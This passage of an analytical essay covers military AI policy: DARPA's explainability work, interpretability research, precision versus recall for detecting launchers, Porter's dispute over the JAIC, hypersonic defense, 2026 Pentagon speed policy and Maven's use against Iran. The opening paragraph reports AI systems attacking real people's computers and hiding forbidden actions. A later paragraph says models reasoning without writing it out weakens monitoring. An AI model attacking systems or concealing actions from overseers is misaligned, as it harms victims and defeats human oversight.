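Tompkins's point about reliability was better supported. General-purpose models still do worse on unfamiliar views and can follow instructions that an attacker has planted. More capable systems have also brought problems that a classifier could not cause. Lindsey (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's Claude models and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. None of this shows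 that a third-wave design would have done better. When Steven Walker ran DARPA, he told Federal News Network that its third-wave work was "very nascent", and in 2022 Tompkins was still waiting for it to mature.

### What became of explanation

DARPA's Explainable AI program predated AI Next. The agency planned it in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* describes work on more explainable models, ways of presenting explanations, and the psychology of useful explanations. The goal was for people to trust a system appropriately, which includes doubting it when it is likely to be wrong. Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017) lists questions a user should be able to answer, including "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?"

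One of Highnam's slides gives an example of such an explanation: "This is a Russian tank, it has a rounded front fender." An analyst can check the fender. If the reason given were the pavement under the vehicle, engineers would know that the classifier had learned the wrong thing. These explanations help only if the stated reason is the one that produced the answer, because a plausible but false explanation could make people trust a bad system more.

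As the program ended, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues reviewed its successes and failures in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021). The following April, Tompkins still listed explainability among the areas DARPA was exploring.

Language models can write out their reasoning before they respond, but they can also do some of it without writing it down, so the written reasoning explains their answers less fully than it first seemed to. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI had found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. On this evidence, written reasoning is becoming a less dependable explanation as models improve.

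Anthropic's interpretability team had long tried to work out the complete mechanism inside a model. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had moved toward safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months, partly because the original goal had proved so difficult. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language has worked better. Anthropic now uses tools that do this in monitoring, though Lindsey cautioned that they are not reliable enough to be the main defense.

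Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one of these translators from two language models. The first receives a list of numbers, h, recorded inside the model under study, and writes a description. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers, producing ĥ. Training reduces the average of

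|h − ĥ|²

so the description has to carry information about the original numbers. The rebuilt numbers captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals.

The method helped researchers investigate a real fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in other languages. However, the formula does not require descriptions to be true. Some contained false details, such as naming a king who appeared nowhere in the text, although the general theme was usually right. The descriptions are therefore much more useful to an investigator who has time to check them than to an analyst who must decide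 quickly whether to believe a label.

Some researchers still expect a fuller understanding. In October 2026 Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90 percent of neurons' responses in one language model, Qwen3-32B, had one main job and only 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. The estimate is based on preliminary checks, and Cammarata offers it as a working hypothesis. In 2023 a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 percent of neurons in the model it examined. Even if the hypothesis is right, knowing what each neuron responds to only begins to address Gunning's question about trust, because a model's output depends on how a great many neurons act together on a particular input.

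## What she asked of the military before it relied on AI

DARPA's research could make machine learning better, but Porter thought the military also had to get better at deciding when to use it. In her 2018 testimony and at the GEOINT Symposium six months later, she described what a project needed first. Its developers had to define the problem with the system's users and know that they could get suitable data. They needed a numerical measure of success tied to the mission, and a measurement of how well the military already did the job. Other people had to be able to reproduce the results, and the whole system had to be secure. Few of these requirements are specific to AI, and many restate the Heilmeier questions she had used at IARPA.

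### Cats and missile launchers

Porter told the House subcommittee that commercial image search mostly aims for precision, the share of flagged items that are correct. Someone who asks for pictures of cats is happy if every result shows a cat, and doesn't mind that the search missed thousands of others. An analyst looking for missile launchers cares more about recall, the share of relevant items that a system finds, and may accept false alarms to get it.

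Some invented numbers show how much the choice matters. Suppose that 100 satellite images in a collection of 10,000 each show one launcher, and that two systems search the collection:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 50 | 190 |
| Launchers found | 50 | 95 |
| Launchers missed | 50 | 5 |
| False alarms | 0 | 95 |
| Precision | 100% | 50% |
| Recall | 50% | 95% |
| Images labeled correctly | 99.5% | 99.0% |

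System A would work well for finding pictures of cats, but it misses half the launchers. A scores higher than B in the last row, which is the figure a salesperson might quote. B scores the same there as a program that never flags anything, because 9,900 of the images contain no launcher.

A and B could be the same classifier, because engineers choose how high an image's score must be to raise a flag. If they lower that threshold, the system finds more launchers and raises more false alarms. Going from A to B finds 45 more launchers but raises 95 more false alarms, which is worth it if missing a launcher is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm (95 ÷ 45 ≈ 2.1). B is clearly better if an analyst checks every flag, since a false alarm then takes a few minutes to dismiss, but it would be unacceptable if a weapon fired at every flag.

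Porter also complained that the military often had no such numbers for its existing systems. Without them, she wrote, it could not tell what performance to aim for or whether an improvement would justify its cost. If analysts working alone find 40 of the 100 launchers, even A is an improvement. If they find 97, B does worse than they do and would have to be faster or cheaper to be worth buying.

### The 2019 keynote

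Porter used the same contrast in her June 4, 2019, keynote. Trajectory Magazine's *Activating AI* (2019) quotes her calling AI "a bit of a shiny object" that tempted people to look for problems to use it on. She told developers to start by spending time with the people already dealing with the problem.

She also said, "A pilot is not adoption." A pilot, or small trial, can succeed because the developers chose the data, helped the users and fixed faults by hand. Much of that help disappears once thousands of people use the system. She wanted developers to be open about their methods so that others could check and reproduce the results. She warned that companies that took shortcuts would end up in "pilot purgatory", winning trials but not the larger contracts.

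The keynote is the main evidence that Porter considered AI unready for critical military work. MeriTalk's reporter wrote that AI "isn't ready for prime time" in such uses and probably would not be for some time. Porter's quoted remarks are narrower. She called the combination of brittleness, inconsistent results, spoofing and missing security features a "very big problem" for critical uses. According to Trajectory Magazine, she added that without more ambitious research the military would never "truly rely on these algorithms in mission-critical applications".

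Those quotations support the reporter's summary of her view in 2019. But she does not say in either account how well AI would have to perform to be ready. The right level would differ from mission to mission, but she asked everyone else for numbers, so the lack of one from her is still a gap in her argument.

### The dispute over the JAIC

Porter had expected the JAIC to supply many of those numbers. In 2018 she told Congress that the JAIC would quickly work out the right measures of success for a range of military uses. She also described promising software that predicted when parts of the E-3 Sentry radar aircraft would need maintenance. The JAIC and the Defense Innovation Unit were extending it to other aircraft and to the Army's Bradley fighting vehicle. At the 2019 keynote she said the JAIC "really has the right focus".

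By August 2021, a year after leaving the Pentagon, she had changed her mind. She gave her reasons in an interview with Jordan Schneider and Eric Lofgren for Acquisition Talk, a podcast about defense procurement. The automatic transcript has errors, such as "Jake" for JAIC, so her exact wording is uncertain.

About 55 minutes in, Schneider asked for her view of machine learning. She said that many people thought they could "sprinkle it on top of anything" and improve a system, and that the Pentagon kept proclaiming AI's importance without saying which problems it should solve. She said the JAIC had received a huge budget before anyone decided what to do with it. While in office, she had asked several times how the JAIC would measure success, but she said the question "was not appreciated".

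She conceded that the JAIC's early work on a shared platform and data standards had been worthwhile. She thought its funding then led it into too many separate projects, while Project Maven, a program to find objects in drone video, ran under the Pentagon's intelligence office with no clear connection to the JAIC. Lofgren suggested that the shared tools were the goal, because they would help the rest of the military build AI. Porter called that "squishy" and wanted to know what success would look like and what the intermediate steps were.

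Lofgren was right that shared tools are harder to score than a single product, because their benefits appear in other people's projects. But the JAIC could still have timed how long a military unit took to prepare its data and field a working model, with and without the tools.

The interview gives only Porter's side, and she had helped run a separate office with its own interest in AI. She also judged her own work less strictly. When asked about 5G wireless networks, she said she had done fairly well with the Pentagon's 5G program, citing its published plan, its experiments at many bases and the Marines' interest, but she gave no measured results. The Pentagon merged the JAIC into the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022, but this does not settle the argument, because governments also reorganize successful offices.

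Porter insisted on measurement partly because the Pentagon has no market to correct it. Investors eventually abandon a bad company, she said, but in the Defense Department "stupid has a long tail". In place of a market, she favored the approach of a NASA program that Griffin had started, which helped SpaceX grow. NASA announced what it wanted companies to demonstrate and paid those that succeeded.

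She had little power to impose such discipline on the armed services. She said Senator John McCain had pushed for a separate research office so that independent experts could judge whether a technology was mature before the military bought it. McCain died in 2018, and the services resisted. Her office tried to tell them not to buy a tanker aircraft because it "doesn't tank", she said, and "they gave us the hand". Lofgren worried instead that separating research from purchasing would leave more inventions stuck in the laboratory. Porter answered that rushing immature technology into production caused worse failures.

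### Hypersonic missiles

In 2022 Porter argued for using AI in one of the military's most critical roles, stopping hypersonic missiles. She told a conference panel covered by AFCEA that AI would have to combine readings from many sensors and pass targets "directly from sensor to shooter" without waiting for people, because there would be no time for "guys on consoles". Hypersonic missiles fly at five times the speed of sound or faster, so even the slowest travels roughly 100 kilometers in each minute an operator spends confirming a track.

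This is consistent with what she said in 2019. She could say that the military needs a technology without claiming that it works, and she called hypersonic defense a problem "we don't know how to solve yet". Her answer was AI engineering, which she called a "must-have". Systems engineering for AI had already been one of her two priorities in the 2019 keynote.

The two positions are harder to reconcile if the missiles arrive before the AI meets her conditions. Those conditions suit a military that can keep using people in the meantime, but if people are too slow, waiting means having no defense. Her rule about baselines partly answers this problem. If the present system would stop almost no missiles, software that stopped a third of them would be a large improvement, as long as it rarely fired at the wrong thing.

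That qualification is serious. In 2003, American Patriot air defense batteries, operating largely automatically, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a Defense Science Board finding that operators had no way to question the system when its assumptions failed. Hypersonic defense would also be unusually hard to test. Nobody has thousands of recordings of real attacks, so engineers would have to rely heavily on simulations, and an attacker would use decoys. Porter was asking for AI in a mission where her own conditions are especially hard to meet, and AFCEA's report includes no explanation from her of how much testing would be enough.

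The Pentagon has since planned for such a weapon. In May 2026 Emil Michael, who now holds Griffin's old post, described an autonomous space interceptor that is part of the Golden Dome missile defense project. It is meant to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile releases decoys. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee in *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026) that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", and that different autonomous systems would carry different levels of risk.

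### Speed and testing in 2026

Michael has much of the authority that Porter lacked, but he says his priority is speed. DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Chief Digital and AI Office all report to him, and he told a House subcommittee, in Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*, that Congress had just given him power over the services' technology budgets.

The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, issued its AI strategy in January as a memo from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. "Speed wins," he wrote, and he judged moving too slowly more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". He ordered officials to make the newest commercial models available to the military within 30 days of their public release. He listed "test and evaluation" among the "blockers" to eliminate, and told Michael's office to set up a board that could waive any requirement not set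 by law. By Porter's account, McCain had wanted that office to stop immature technology, but its job now is to remove obstacles to adopting technology.

Michael (2026) made the case for this approach to Congress in *Science and Technology Posture*. He wrote that his office's task was to deliver "battlefield-ready results" faster and on a larger scale than any adversary could, not "to admire small-scale pilot programs." Porter also disliked endless pilots. The best argument for speed is that AI models change every few months, so a year-long review approves a model that is already out of date. Kane and Chaudhry criticize the policy but agree that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal. They report that getting permission to run software on a military network can take 12 to 18 months.

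Michael's evidence of success was mostly about use. GenAI.mil, a service that gives military staff access to commercial language models, had attracted more than 1.4 million users and 65 million prompts in five months. Those figures do not measure performance, since a person who has to rephrase a question five times adds five prompts to the total. He did give a baseline for one example, in which the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the service to write a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks with nine writers. Such orders had previously taken six to nine months, but he gave no measure of this one's quality.

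Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* is only partly fair in objecting that the Pentagon measures success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability. Hegseth's memo calls for measures of speed and usage, but it also orders "mission impact metrics" and makes usage and impact the main basis for future funding. On paper, that is close to what Porter wanted.

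A stronger criticism is that the Pentagon has too few people to do the measuring. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Hegseth cut the staff of the main operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office later dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. The Pentagon relies on tests that vendors provide for their own products. It also missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a 2026 legal commentary, argues that the waiver board turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception.

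President Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 requires more testing work. It gave the Pentagon and intelligence leaders 120 days, until early October, to develop standard methods, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum didn't make any office responsible for assurance or direct money to that work.

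Speed and testing conflict less than either side's language suggests. Building a good test is slow because people have to collect realistic data, agree on the right answers and measure how well humans do. Engineers can then run each new model through it much faster, provided they keep the questions from the companies that train the models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes continuous testing tied to mission needs, which would adapt Porter's demand to software that changes every few months.

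### Maven in the Iran war

Project Maven has grown into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and managing targets, which US forces used in the war on Iran that began in February 2026. In *Science and Technology Posture Hearing*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets. He wrote that the question was no longer "whether it works", but he gave no figure for how many of the targets were correct. About 130 would have been wrong if 99 percent were correct, and about 1,300 if 90 percent were.

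The latest public figures are from 2024, when Maven correctly identified objects 60 percent of the time in Army tests and human analysts did so 84 percent of the time, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Porter had asked for this kind of comparison between people and software doing the same job. The result is too old to show how Maven performed in Iran, and a single accuracy figure does not separate missed targets from false alarms. A system less accurate than an analyst can still be useful if it searches far more video and a person checks what it finds.

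Whether people have time to check is part of the dispute. Representative Sara Jacobs pointed out at the House hearing that the extra reviews in the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive cover individual weapons, not software like Maven that suggests targets earlier in the process. Stanley replied that existing rules on the use of force apply with or without AI, and that people and AI both make mistakes alone but combining them produces better decisions. He may be right, but the Pentagon could test this by comparing the errors of analysts alone, software alone and the two together.

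The most disputed case is an American strike on an Iranian school that killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the evidence pointed to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a specific AI error. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) described press reports in which US officials also blamed overreliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

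None of these explanations involves spoofing. If outdated intelligence was the cause, the case supports Porter's advice to treat AI as one part of a larger system. Software can recognize a building correctly, and the strike can still be a disaster because the database entry on who uses it is years old. Stanley made a similar point about Maven's early years, writing that the best computer vision models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow". Testing the vision model alone would not catch an old database entry, so testers would also have to examine the records and the people who rely on them.
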